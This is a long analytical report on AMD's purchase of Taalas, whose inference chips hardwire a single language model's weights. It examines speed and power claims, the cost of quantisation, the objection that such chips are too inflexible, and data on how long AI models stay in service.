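# AMD's Taalas chips and the objection that a single-model chip is too inflexible

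## How a chip built for one model works

Taalas, a company in Toronto, designs chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each chip has one model built into its circuitry, so running a different model requires a different chip. In exchange, Taalas offers answers many times faster, and for less electricity, than the general-purpose chips that now run almost all AI. The objection is that AI models go out of date quickly. A chip that permanently holds an old model looks like a poor purchase unless the savings come early or the model stays useful for longer than people expect.

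Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded Taalas in 2023. All three had worked at AMD and then at Tenstorrent, an AI chip company that Ljubisa Bajic had also founded. When Taalas showed its first chip in February 2026, it had 25 employees and had spent $30 million of the more than $200 million it had raised, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

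AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, but gave no price. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD declared the purchase complete on 17 November. Citing AMD's quarterly report, 박 put the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions, so AMD may pay as little as about $1.5 billion. AMD plans to incorporate the technology into its line of AI accelerators and to build systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs.

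### Why memory sets the speed of a GPU

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model writes. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and Taalas's chips do only this.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. It writes them one at a time. To get the next token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

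A model like Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in mid-2024, uses practically all its weights to produce each token. The arithmetic is only one multiplication and one addition per weight, but getting the weights to where the arithmetic happens is harder. A GPU is a programmable accelerator, so it can load any model's weights from memory. It keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, because the processor has far too little room for them. It has to read them all again for each new token. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* explains that the processor works faster than data can reach it and so spends much of its time idle, a kind of bottleneck that engineers call the "memory wall".

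The limit is easy to work out for one user. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights. At 16 bits each, or two bytes, they take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia rates the memory of its H200, a widely used data-centre GPU, at 4.8 terabytes per second. So:

4,800 GB per second ÷ 16 GB per token = 300 tokens per second

This ceiling applies to a single user at 16 bits however fast the H200's arithmetic units are, as long as each token needs its own pass through the weights. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, citing Nvidia's baseline data, gives the H200's speed on this model as about 230 tokens per second, or 77% of the ceiling. Real memory rarely sustains its rated speed, and the GPU also has to read other data, including the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation's earlier tokens so that the GPU doesn't have to compute them again. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the cache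 takes up roughly a quarter of a gigabyte after 2,000 tokens, which is small compared with the weights.

GPU operators commonly work around the limit in two ways. One is quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. At 8 bits the same model takes 8 gigabytes and the H200's ceiling doubles to 600 tokens per second; at 4 bits it doubles again to 1,200. However, coarser weights can make the answers worse. The other is batching. Once the GPU has fetched a weight, it can use it for fifty conversations as easily as for one, which greatly increases the chip's total output. No single user's answer gets faster, though, and with large batches each user waits longer. According to The Next Platform, an operator who wants quick responses has to put fewer users on each GPU and pay more for each token.

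### Weights in the wiring

An alternative to HBM is to keep all the weights on the processor itself. HBM uses DRAM, which is dense and cheap, but Bajic points out in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that factories cannot make processors with the DRAM process. On-chip memory is usually SRAM instead, which is very fast but very bulky. A standard SRAM cell needs six transistors to hold one bit, so at 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B would need 768 billion transistors for storage alone. Some companies keep the weights in SRAM anyway. Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, builds a processor the size of an entire silicon wafer, and it gives off 15 kilowatts of heat, according to heise online.

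Taalas uses mask ROM, a much older type of memory. A factory prints a chip in layers, using a patterned plate called a mask for each one. In mask ROM, the pattern encodes the data. A connection at a given spot stands for one value, and a missing connection stands for another. Old video game cartridges stored their programs this way. Nobody can rewrite a mask ROM after it leaves the factory, but its cells can be tiny because they need no circuitry for changing their contents.

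The chip also does its arithmetic where the weights are stored. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication for them, but he would not say how. Fixing the weights in advance should help, because an ordinary multiplier must handle any two numbers and is among the larger circuits in an AI processor. A four-bit weight has only sixteen possible values, so a circuit could compute the sixteen possible products of an input once and use the wiring at each weight to select the right one. It is not public whether Taalas does this.

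The first chip has 53 billion transistors. At one transistor per weight, the model's 8 billion weights use roughly 15% of them. Storing the same weights in SRAM, even at three bits each, would take roughly 144 billion transistors, nearly three times as many as the whole chip has.

The weights stay in place on a finished chip, and the numbers that represent the user's text pass through the circuitry that holds them. A separate area of SRAM on the same chip stores anything that has to change during use, including the KV cache and any LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the fixed model's behaviour. The SRAM probably accounts for much of the remaining transistor count. A KV cache for 2,000 tokens would need more than 12 billion transistors at 16 bits, although Taalas may well store it more compactly.

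A hardwired chip has one model's weights fixed at manufacture. Running another model requires a new version, though Taalas says only two of the chip's layers have to change. Notebookcheck compares this with cryptocurrency mining, where chips made for one calculation have largely replaced general-purpose processors. The comparison is fair on efficiency, but Bitcoin miners have computed the same function since 2009, and no language model has stayed in use for nearly that long.

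### The first chip, HC1

In February 2026, Taalas showed a chip called HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B and which Taalas labels a technology demonstrator. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it on a 6-nanometre process, which is several years behind the newest. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece. It has no HBM and does not need liquid cooling.

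Each HC1 sits on a card that plugs into an ordinary server. Bajic told The Next Platform that a card draws about 200 watts and a server with ten of them draws 2,500. The server's total includes its two conventional processors, which may be why The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports 250 watts per card, a tenth of that total.

Taalas picked the model because, Bajic writes, it was small and openly available, which made it easy to put into hardware. The model was already old by the standards of the field, and a compressed copy can run, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer. HC1 therefore shows that the method works, but not that anyone would want to buy this particular model in permanent form.

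Larger models need more chips or denser ones. The second generation, HC2, should hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, against 8 billion on HC1. A model with a trillion weights would then need about fifty chips, each computing some of the layers and passing its results to the next. The links between chips can be slow by data-centre standards because they carry only these intermediate results, not the weights. In February, Taalas had only a simulation for a model of this class. It showed DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, running at around 12,000 tokens per second for each user. Splitting a model across some thirty chips is a different engineering problem from fitting a small one on a single chip, so HC1's results do little to show whether it will work.

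### How fast it is, and compared with what

Taalas advertises about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* has the exact figure, 16,960. Taalas measured this in its own laboratory, at a sequence length that its chart labels "1k/1k", which by the usual convention means about a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output. The rivals' figures on the chart come from elsewhere. Those for Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq, three makers of specialised inference chips, come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. These are the speeds as heise online reports them, with the multiples worked out from the exact HC1 figure:

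| Hardware running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second per user | Who measured it | HC1 is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas | – |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis | 9 times |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis | 19 times |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis | 28 times |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia | about 73 times |

The last row shows where the figure of 73 times the speed of an H200 comes from, which SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) repeated when AMD announced the deal. Another published figure is 48 times Nvidia's speed. That would imply a baseline of about 350 tokens per second, which is more than an H200 can deliver to one user at 16 bits but well within reach of the newer B200. Nvidia rates the B200's memory at about 8 terabytes per second, which allows at most 500 tokens per second. Taalas's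 chart includes a B200 that the company tested itself, so the two figures most likely refer to different Nvidia chips.

ITdaily gives another number for the B200, 594 tokens per second, and uses it to calculate the "28 times" in its headline. The number looks doubtful because it is above the 16-bit ceiling for a single B200 and suspiciously close to the speed of Groq's hardware. ITdaily may have misread the chart.

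Several journalists tried the public chatbot that Taalas runs on HC1. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second and ITdaily got 15,735. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions. These figures are not an independent benchmark, because at least some come from the chatbot's own counter and the prompts were short. Still, long answers appeared at once, which would have been difficult for a chip with a tenth of the claimed speed. The claimed speed for a single user is accurate to within ten per cent.

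Its meaning for a business is less clear, because few GPU operators serve one user at a time. If an H200 could sustain 230 tokens per second for each of 74 simultaneous users, it would generate as many total tokens as an HC1 serving one. The factor of 73 therefore measures how long a person waits for an answer. It doesn't measure how many GPUs one HC1 can replace, so it is a poor guide for a buyer who cares mainly about cost per token.

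SiliconANGLE includes "one-tenth the power" in its comparison with the H200, but Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, only three and a half times what an HC1 card draws. In the original announcement, Bajic claims a tenth of the power in the same sentence as a speed "nearly 10X" the state of the art. His chart shows Cerebras as the state of the art, but he doesn't say which system he is comparing power with.

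### What the compression costs

HC1 does not hold Llama 3.1 8B as Meta published it. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas quantised it to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, a 6-bit number 64, and a 3-bit number only eight. (The four-bit transistor that Bajic described does not quite match this mixture, and Taalas has not explained the difference.)

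Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with the same model on a GPU, and attributes the unusual format to the lack of a standard for low-precision weights when the design began. The Weekly Kaitchup, whose author worked on quantisation for Taalas as a contractor, says the compression "clearly impacts model quality". Neither gives a benchmark score, so the size of the loss is unclear. Research on the same family of models suggests it could be substantial. Tests of Llama 3.1 have found 8-bit versions practically as good as the original and 4-bit versions often close behind, but these reassuring results don't extend down to three bits.

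Compression also makes HC1's speed lead look larger. The H200's 230 tokens per second looks like a 16-bit result. If all the weights were cut to three bits, the model would shrink to 3 gigabytes and the H200's ceiling would rise to 1,600 tokens per second. HC1 would still be at least ten times faster for a single user, which is a large lead for a chip on an older process but much less than 73 times.

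For HC2, Taalas is moving to standard 4-bit floating-point weights, which Bajic expects to fix the quality problem. Research on 4-bit models makes that plausible. If the weights turn out to be too coarse, a GPU operator can load a more precise copy of the same model, but a hardwired chip's precision is as permanent as its weights. Taalas therefore has to choose the right precision before the factory makes the first chip.

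## What the analysts object to and how Taalas and AMD answer

In August 2026, shortly after AMD announced the deal, the trade publication Network World quoted analysts who thought such chips suited only mature, high-volume enterprise inference. That would exclude companies that are still trying out models, move to each new release, or need only a modest number of answers a day.

Other specialists came to nearly the same view. *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips*, from the server review site ServeTheHome, calls the approach most attractive for "stable, high-volume inference". TNW's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* says Taalas offers extreme efficiency "for a model that has stopped moving". Even AMD, which has every reason to describe the market broadly, speaks of "real-time, high-volume applications". Nobody in this argument thinks a hardwired chip can replace GPUs in general,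 but they disagree about how much AI work is stable and high-volume enough to justify one, and about whether faster chipmaking would increase that amount.

### What "too inflexible" means

The objection contains four claims, and an answer to one of them often leaves the others standing.

The best-known objection is that customers replace their models quickly. A hardwired chip may work as well after two years as when it was installed, but by then its model may be too outdated for anyone to want its answers. However, a new release doesn't force customers to switch. ServeTheHome cites gpt-oss as a counterexample, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, a year before the AMD deal. Both were still in use in August 2026, although ServeTheHome considers them well behind the best models of their size. It attributes this to the many businesses that adopted them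 early and built working processes around them, which left a "base load" of demand that persists for some time.

ServeTheHome gives no usage figures, and gpt-oss is an easy example to pick in hindsight, while a chipmaker has to choose the model in advance. Harold writes in *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*, published by the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, that Taalas as an independent company had to pick the right model, get the chip built, find enough customers, and hope the model still mattered when the chips arrived. A mistake at any of these points could leave it with chips nobody wanted.

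The next objection is that a finished chip cannot switch to a different model when its customers want to. Nobody disputes this. Harold thinks such a chip challenges an assumption behind the whole accelerator market, that a processor is valuable partly because it can run future models. The problem also affects minor updates. Developers sometimes retrain a model slightly to correct a fault, which changes its weights. A hardwired chip keeps the old weights, so the fault remains except where a LoRA adapter can correct it.

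The third claim concerns volume. Someone has to pay for the masks and engineering behind each new version, whether the factory then makes fifty chips or fifty thousand. A fast chip also needs a great deal of work to keep it busy. At its advertised speed, one HC1 running all day would write:

16,960 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds = about 1.5 billion tokens

If a company has 10,000 employees and each uses 20,000 tokens a day, or roughly 15,000 words, one HC1 could generate the day's total in a little over three hours. A standard silicon wafer fits about sixty chips of this size, so even the working chips from one wafer would far exceed the company's needs. The word "enterprise" in the Network World summary is therefore a little puzzling. For a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B, the natural buyer seems to be a cloud company that serves many businesses rather than a single business.

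Software agents, which use a model to carry out a task in many steps, often without a person reading the intermediate output, could change this. Harold notes that a chatbot has little reason to write much faster than its user can read, but that agents passing work to one another have no such limit, so for them "task speed becomes money". Agents can also use far more tokens than a person asking questions.

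The last claim is that an operator cannot give an idle hardwired chip other work. For example, a cloud company might offer two models, one popular during the day and the other at night, that each need 100 machines at their busiest and 20 at their quietest. With GPUs, the company can run both on 120 machines, because it can load the night model onto most of them when demand for the day model falls. With hardwired chips, it needs 100 machines for each model, or 200 in total, and 80 are idle at any given time. The hardwired machines therefore have to save enough money while running to make up for the time they sit idle.

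The same problem comes up again when operators retire the model. The owner of an old GPU can still earn money by using it for less demanding work or selling it to someone who has such work. Only someone who wants that particular model would buy an old hardwired chip.

### Taalas's answer: make the next chip quickly

Taalas accepts that each chip will only ever run one model, but disputes that this is as expensive as it sounds. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, relays the company's claim that only two of a chip's more than 100 layers have to change between versions, and that a new version takes about two months. ServeTheHome adds that these two layers determine the dimensions of the model's tables of weights as well as the weights themselves. If so, the next model need not have exactly the same shape as the last one.

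AnySilicon, a website about the chip industry, compares Taalas's method to structured ASICs, which are chips that a factory makes to a common pattern and then customises for each buyer in the last few layers. They attracted a lot of interest in the 2000s because a customer could get something close to a custom chip without paying for a full set of masks. They remained a niche product because fully custom chips were better and reprogrammable ones were easier to change. Taalas faces similar competition from both, but it claims a much bigger advantage over reprogrammable chips than structured ASICs had.

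Taalas's strongest argument is that GPU buyers pay for flexibility whether or not they use it. A GPU's memory system is designed to let the chip run any model. An owner who runs the same model all year pays for that memory system, and for the electricity to move the same weights back and forth, but gets very little in return. Harold applies this argument to very large volumes. He writes that models change too fast during training for anything but a general-purpose chip, but that once a system has to read the same weights "billions or trillions of times", the hardware that keeps it flexible starts to look expensive. A single HC1 would use its weights more than a billion times in one busy day.

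A chip therefore need not last as long as a GPU to be worth buying. XPU.pub, a website about AI processors, concedes that a one-year life "sounds wasteful" but suggests that the Taalas chip may still be cheaper because one can replace several GPUs. This is the right comparison, but its result depends on how many GPUs one chip replaces, and HC1's speed advantage for a single user does not establish that number.

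Changing only two layers makes it cheaper to prepare a new version, but it doesn't update the chips that customers have already bought. If a company runs 1,000 hardwired chips and wants to move to a new model, it needs 1,000 new chips made, tested, mounted on cards and installed, whereas a GPU owner can just download the model. Fast chipmaking therefore helps most when a customer is buying new capacity anyway, and much less when the customer would have to throw away working chips.

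Large models make the schedule riskier, because each needs a whole set of different chips. ServeTheHome asks what happens if a model needs ten different chips and the tenth comes back from the factory with a fault. The other nine batches have to wait, since nine-tenths of a model is no use to anyone. To get a rough idea of the risk, suppose that each design has a 95% chance of working the first time and that the chances are independent:

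- for one chip, the chance that everything works is 95%
- for ten chips, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%
- for the thirty or so chips that DeepSeek R1 would need, it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%

The real odds are probably better than this. All the chips in a set share nearly all their layers, so a fault in the common part would show up on the first chip and Taalas could correct it for all of them. But the 95% is only an assumption, and Taalas has so far shown a working product on one chip. ServeTheHome acknowledges that ten versions that differ in two layers need far fewer expensive masks than ten unrelated chips would. The set would also be awkward to maintain, because an operator would need spares of every type.

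gpt-oss shows how soon this problem would arise. The larger of the two models has about 117 billion weights, so it would need six HC2 chips at the 20 billion weights that Taalas plans for each. The smaller one has about 21 billion and would only just miss fitting on one. Even the models that ServeTheHome uses to argue for long service lives would probably need more than one chip.

### AMD's answer: keep the GPUs as well

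AMD answers the objection by offering customers flexible chips alongside the hardwired ones, rather than by arguing that a hardwired chip can be flexible. When AMD announced the deal, Vamsi Boppana, who runs its AI group, said the company's range gives customers "the flexibility to deploy the right compute solutions for every AI workload". In the combined systems AMD plans, work that changes often would stay on the Instinct GPUs, and only the stable part would move to hardwired chips.

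This answer deals well with the problem of idle chips. Take the cloud company with two models again. Each model always needs at least 20 machines, so the company could buy 20 hardwired machines for each and cover the rest of the demand with GPUs. In this table, each machine does the same amount of work, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Type of fleet | Hardwired machines | GPU machines | Total | Idle at any time |
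|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Hardwired only | 200 | 0 | 200 | 80 |
| Both | 40 | 80 | 120 | 0 |

The mixed fleet has no idle machines, and its hardwired chips run day and night. But those chips do only a third of the work, so the company saves money on at most a third of its bill. If demand for one of the models disappears, its 20 machines still become useless, a much smaller loss than 100 would have been.

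Harold thinks AMD is in a much better position than Taalas was alone. He thinks a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) might hesitate to buy a chip that runs only one model, but might be more comfortable buying a system that keeps most of the work on programmable hardware and gives one important, stable part its own chip. He also cites a suggestion by the Chinese commentator Yao Jinxin to divide the work within a single model and put only some of its weights on hardwired chips. Harold doubts the division will turn out exactly that way, but he considers the principle sound.

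AMD's chief executive has accepted much of the analysts' objection. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, reported that Lisa Su said at a product launch in July 2026 that there is no one-size-fits-all solution in chips. But Su also said she expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models. AMD agreed to buy Taalas a few weeks later. The purchase is consistent with her forecast if AMD sees hardwired chips as a sideline in a very large market. TNW concludes that AMD has bet on a future in which inference is "narrow, fast, and etched in place", but Su's forecast doesn't support that. TNW itself notes that AMD has signed deals with Anthropic and OpenAI for gigawatts of GPUs, and those deals are a far bigger bet on flexible chips.

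Su uses the word "flexible" in two ways, which can confuse the argument. In her forecast about GPUs, it describes a chip that can run many models. But when AMD announced a partnership with Cerebras, also in July, she said that the growing diversity of inference "requires a more flexible approach", meaning a data centre with several kinds of machine, each suited to different work. A hardwired chip can be part of such a data centre without being able to run many models itself. But the customer then has to buy enough different machines and predict fairly well how much work each will get.

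Boppana's comment on the completed purchase in November has a similar weakness. 박 reported him as saying that inference is evolving rapidly and that customers need a variety of hardware suited to their own tasks. Rapid change is a good reason for AMD to offer many products, but it is also one of the main reasons for a customer not to buy a chip that can't change.

AMD's partnership with Cerebras creates another difficulty for Taalas. AMD plans to build Cerebras chips into its systems before the end of 2026, according to 권. These chips are programmable and, though much slower than HC1, answer a single user several times faster than an H200. A customer who mainly wants quick answers can get them from Cerebras and keep the freedom to change models. Nvidia has also chosen a programmable design for quick answers. It reportedly paid about $20 billion in December 2025 for technology from Groq, nearly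 seven times the most that AMD could pay for Taalas. Taalas will win customers who have these options only if its chips are much cheaper to run, or so much faster that the difference matters for the customer's work.

AMD has not named a model, a customer or a launch date for a hardwired product. XPU.pub lists what it might do with the company:

- drop the technology and give the staff other work
- sell Taalas chips as an alternative to Instinct GPUs
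- sell them as a companion to those GPUs
- combine the technology with an FPGA, a type of chip whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture

AMD's announcements suggest that it plans to use Taalas's technology in a companion chip. Dropping the technology would contradict them, and it would mean AMD had spent a lot just to hire people. Taalas had 25 employees in February, so even the minimum price of about $1.5 billion works out to about $60 million per employee.

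### Futurum's answer: the chip was never the point

A third view is that AMD bought Taalas mainly for its way of making chips and the people who developed it, rather than for the inference chip both sides are arguing about. The analyst Brendan Burke takes this view in Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), where he calls the inference chip "the cover story". Futurum discloses that it has done research or advisory work for companies mentioned in the article, but doesn't name them.

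Burke points out that large companies normally take several years to develop a chip. Taalas built software that turns a trained model's weights into a design ready for tape-out, the point at which the designer sends it to the factory. He believes a company like AMD could not have developed this software itself in a reasonable time. Ten days before the deal, Synopsys, which makes chip design software, had introduced a system built with Microsoft in which AI agents do much of the ordinary design work, from the first specification to finding errors. AMD was already evaluating it. Burke expects that combining this system with Taalas's software would let AMD produce specialised chips about as often as developers release models.

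Those chips need not be entirely hardwired. AMD has already worked with Meta to adapt an MI450-class GPU to Meta's needs, and the result is still a GPU. Burke can imagine AMD next customising a quarter of a GPU for a particular buyer. He does not assume that AMD will continue the HC1 line in its current form. He reasons partly that AI work is dividing into specialised areas while new chips are getting cheaper to design, so more of these areas will become large enough to justify the cost of their own chips. He sees the same specialisation in AMD's ordinary processors, where the newest generation includes a 256-core version for dense cloud data centres and a version with 96 faster cores for controlling GPUs.

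Harold also thinks the process may be worth more than the product. He values it as a repeatable way to turn a trained model into a chip in about two months, and he expects AMD to use it for that. Burke goes further and sees it as a step towards faster chip design in general.

Burke's argument is weakest here. Taalas's software fills in two layers of a chip whose other layers already exist. Designing a new section of a GPU is much harder, because engineers have to work out new circuits and check that they behave correctly with everything around them. A tool that is very good at filling in a fixed pattern may be little help with that. Burke also stresses the founders' knowledge of AMD's instruction sets, the basic commands its chips execute. But AMD introduced the Instinct line only at the end of 2016, the year Ljubisa Bajic founded Tenstorrent. The founders would know the older graphics chips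 from which Instinct developed, which is useful, but less so than experience with the current ones.

Futurum's view also does less to answer the objection than it first appears to. If Burke is right, AMD may have made a good purchase even if single-model chips sell badly, but that doesn't help a customer decide whether to buy one. His doubt about the future of the HC1 line even suggests that he partly agrees with the sceptics. He sensibly proposes watching whether AMD keeps selling hardwired chips or uses Taalas's methods to adapt its other products for large customers. He gives AMD about twelve months to extend that kind of work beyond Meta.

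### The facts that would settle it

For a buyer, most of this comes down to one comparison. A hardwired chip is worthwhile if the total saving is greater than the extra cost of having a chip that only runs one model. The saving is roughly:

saving per token × tokens per month × months in use

The months in use are what remains of the model's service life after the chip arrives. If customers keep a model for twelve months after its release and the chips take two months, the chips have ten months to earn back their cost. If customers keep it for only six months, the chips have four. The disagreement therefore depends on four questions of fact:

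- **Service life and volume.** How long do businesses keep using one version of a model, and how much of their work goes to it? The sceptics expect most versions to be gone too soon, while ServeTheHome's example suggests that a popular one can last at least a year.
- **Turnaround time.** Can Taalas really produce a chip in two months, and does that period end with finished silicon or with servers that customers can use? If the whole process took six months, a model with a one-year life would have only half of it left.
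- **Remaining flexibility.** How much can an owner still change on a finished chip? If small additions can keep an old model useful, the chip can stay in service after the original version would have retired.
- **Break-even.** How many months of savings does it take to cover the one-time cost of a model-specific chip? XPU.pub thinks that a year in service may be enough. Harold suggests that, if AMD can make the process routine, the time needed may be "not nearly as long as we assumed", but he doesn't put a number on it.

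## How long models stay in use and how much enterprise work rests on one

A model's service life, the time one version stays in production use, matters more to the owner of a hardwired chip than the gap between releases, because customers have to switch only when the old version is no longer available. They may switch earlier if a newer one is better or cheaper.

### How often new versions appear

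The table below covers three families of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell only access. It leaves out previews. Claude Opus and Claude Fable are among Anthropic's most capable models, and Gemini Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line. The dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's release notes, except that those for November and December 2026 come from the copy of Google's notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The first three Opus dates come from the models' names and can be a few weeks earlier than the launch.

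| Model | Released | Days since previous version | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | – | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 83 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 88 | 22 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 96 | not before 5 February 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | not before 16 April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | not before 28 May 2027 |
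| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | not before 24 July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 | not before 22 September 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | – | not before 9 June 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 | not before 1 September 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 | not before 9 November 2027 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | – | 1 June 2026 |
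| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 June 2025 | 132 | 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 336 | 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 | no date yet |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 | 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 | no date yet |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 71 | no date yet |

(Gemini 4 Hydrogen has dropped the Flash name, but Google's launch notes treat it as the model to move to from 3.8 Flash.)

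The 15 gaps have a median of 70 days. If Taalas needs about two months to make a chip, a customer who always wants the newest version would get the chip about ten days before the next model came out, so the inflexibility objection holds for that customer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, change more slowly. These dates come from Google and from Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use such models:

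| Family | Major versions | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2.5 in September 2024, 3 in April 2025, 3.5 in February 2026 | 7 and 10 |
| Gemma (Google) | 2 in July 2024, 3 in March 2025, 4 in April 2026 | 8 and 13 |
| Llama (Meta) | 3 in April 2024, 4 in April 2025 | 12 |

The median of these five gaps is ten months. The comparison somewhat overstates the time between open-model releases because the table counts only major versions. For example, Alibaba published an improved Qwen 3 in July 2025, three months after the original.

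### How long old versions stay available

The next table includes models that are still running, because a list of retired models alone would contain too many short-lived ones to give a fair estimate of service life. It covers 25 general-purpose text models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released between January and November 2025. Of these, 23 have a retirement date, and the other two count as still running. OpenAI's dates come from its *Deprecations* list and a later version of the same list.

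| Developer | Models | Median months available | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (7) | Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5; Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 12 to almost 15 (Haiku 4.5 still running after 14) |
| OpenAI (13) | o1-pro, o3-mini, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini; three sizes of GPT-4.1; three sizes of GPT-5; GPT-5 pro; GPT-5.1 | 18 | 14 to 21 |
| Google (5) | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | about 17 | 15 to at least 17 |
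| All (25) | | about 16 | 12 to 21 |

A typical closed model from 2025 was therefore available for about 16 months, or seven times the median gap between releases. Claude Opus 4 was still on sale after five newer versions of Opus had appeared. A chip that arrived two months after a typical model's release would have had about 14 months of use left.

That is an upper limit, because a model can stay available long after most customers have left. Suppose a successor appears every 70 days, and a version loses half its remaining traffic each time. After a year, five successors have appeared and the version has about 3% of its original traffic. It is still on sale, but a company that bought enough chips for the first month's traffic would have almost all of them idle, so single-model chips make sense only for the traffic that stays.

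Some customers do want to stay on an older model. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a post on Google's developer forum, Marián describes a business that was about to launch an application on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chosen for its price, when it found that the model would be discontinued in two months. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some paying users said they needed more time to move their work, so the company restored it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, but business customers can use it through the API until January 2027. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's official shutdown.

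The reason developers give for retiring models also applies less to Taalas's chips. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, which makes sense with GPUs because any machine running an old model could run a new one. A hardwired chip can't run the new model. Switching it off saves electricity and rack space but produces no extra tokens from the new model, so its owner would have good reason to keep selling the old model, perhaps at a discount, for as long as anyone wanted it. Models may retire after 16 months partly because GPUs can be reassigned to newer ones.

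Google's recent record is much worse for a chipmaker. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days and will replace Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model, after 63. In both cases it sends customers' requests to the successor automatically. A chip that took two months to make would arrive at about the time either model was retired. Google has also reversed its plans. On 18 September 2026 it announced that its 2.5 models were not due for retirement and would remain available "until further notice", but on 2 November it said it would retire 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 1 December. If a chipmaker had started such a chip on the day of the September announcement, it would have been usable for about two weeks.

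However, the cheapest models sometimes last longest. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when it retired the two larger 2.5 models. Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest line, and Haiku 4.5 is the only one of the company's seven models in the table without a retirement date. An earlier version, Claude 3 Haiku, lasted 25 months, longer than the Sonnet and Opus models of the same generation. OpenAI did the opposite, shutting down the smallest GPT-4.1 model almost three months before the larger ones are due to be retired. Still, the pattern at Google and Anthropic is encouraging for Taalas, whose technology is easiest to apply to small models.

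### Llama 3.1 8B after two years

Taalas showed HC1 in February 2026, 19 months after Meta released the model it runs. Most of the closed models in the sample would have been retired by that age. An open-weight model has no such end date, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Cloud companies that host open models sometimes drop old ones. DigitalOcean, for example, deactivates retired models, so requests to them fail. But a customer can move the same weights to another host or its own machines.

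Llama 3.1 8B is still very popular by one measure, downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for open models. Lambert and Brand found that people and programs had downloaded its chat version 152.4 million times by 23 May 2026, more than any other model with 7 to 9 billion weights. Qwen3-8B, a newer rival of the same size, had 63 million downloads. Llama has been out longer, but it also leads in average downloads per month since release, with roughly 6.9 million to Qwen's 4.8 million.

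Llama did badly on another measure, paid use through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of the tokens that open models handled there peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August. Because the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, the zero means that no Llama model of any size was in the top ten half a year before Taalas showed its chip.

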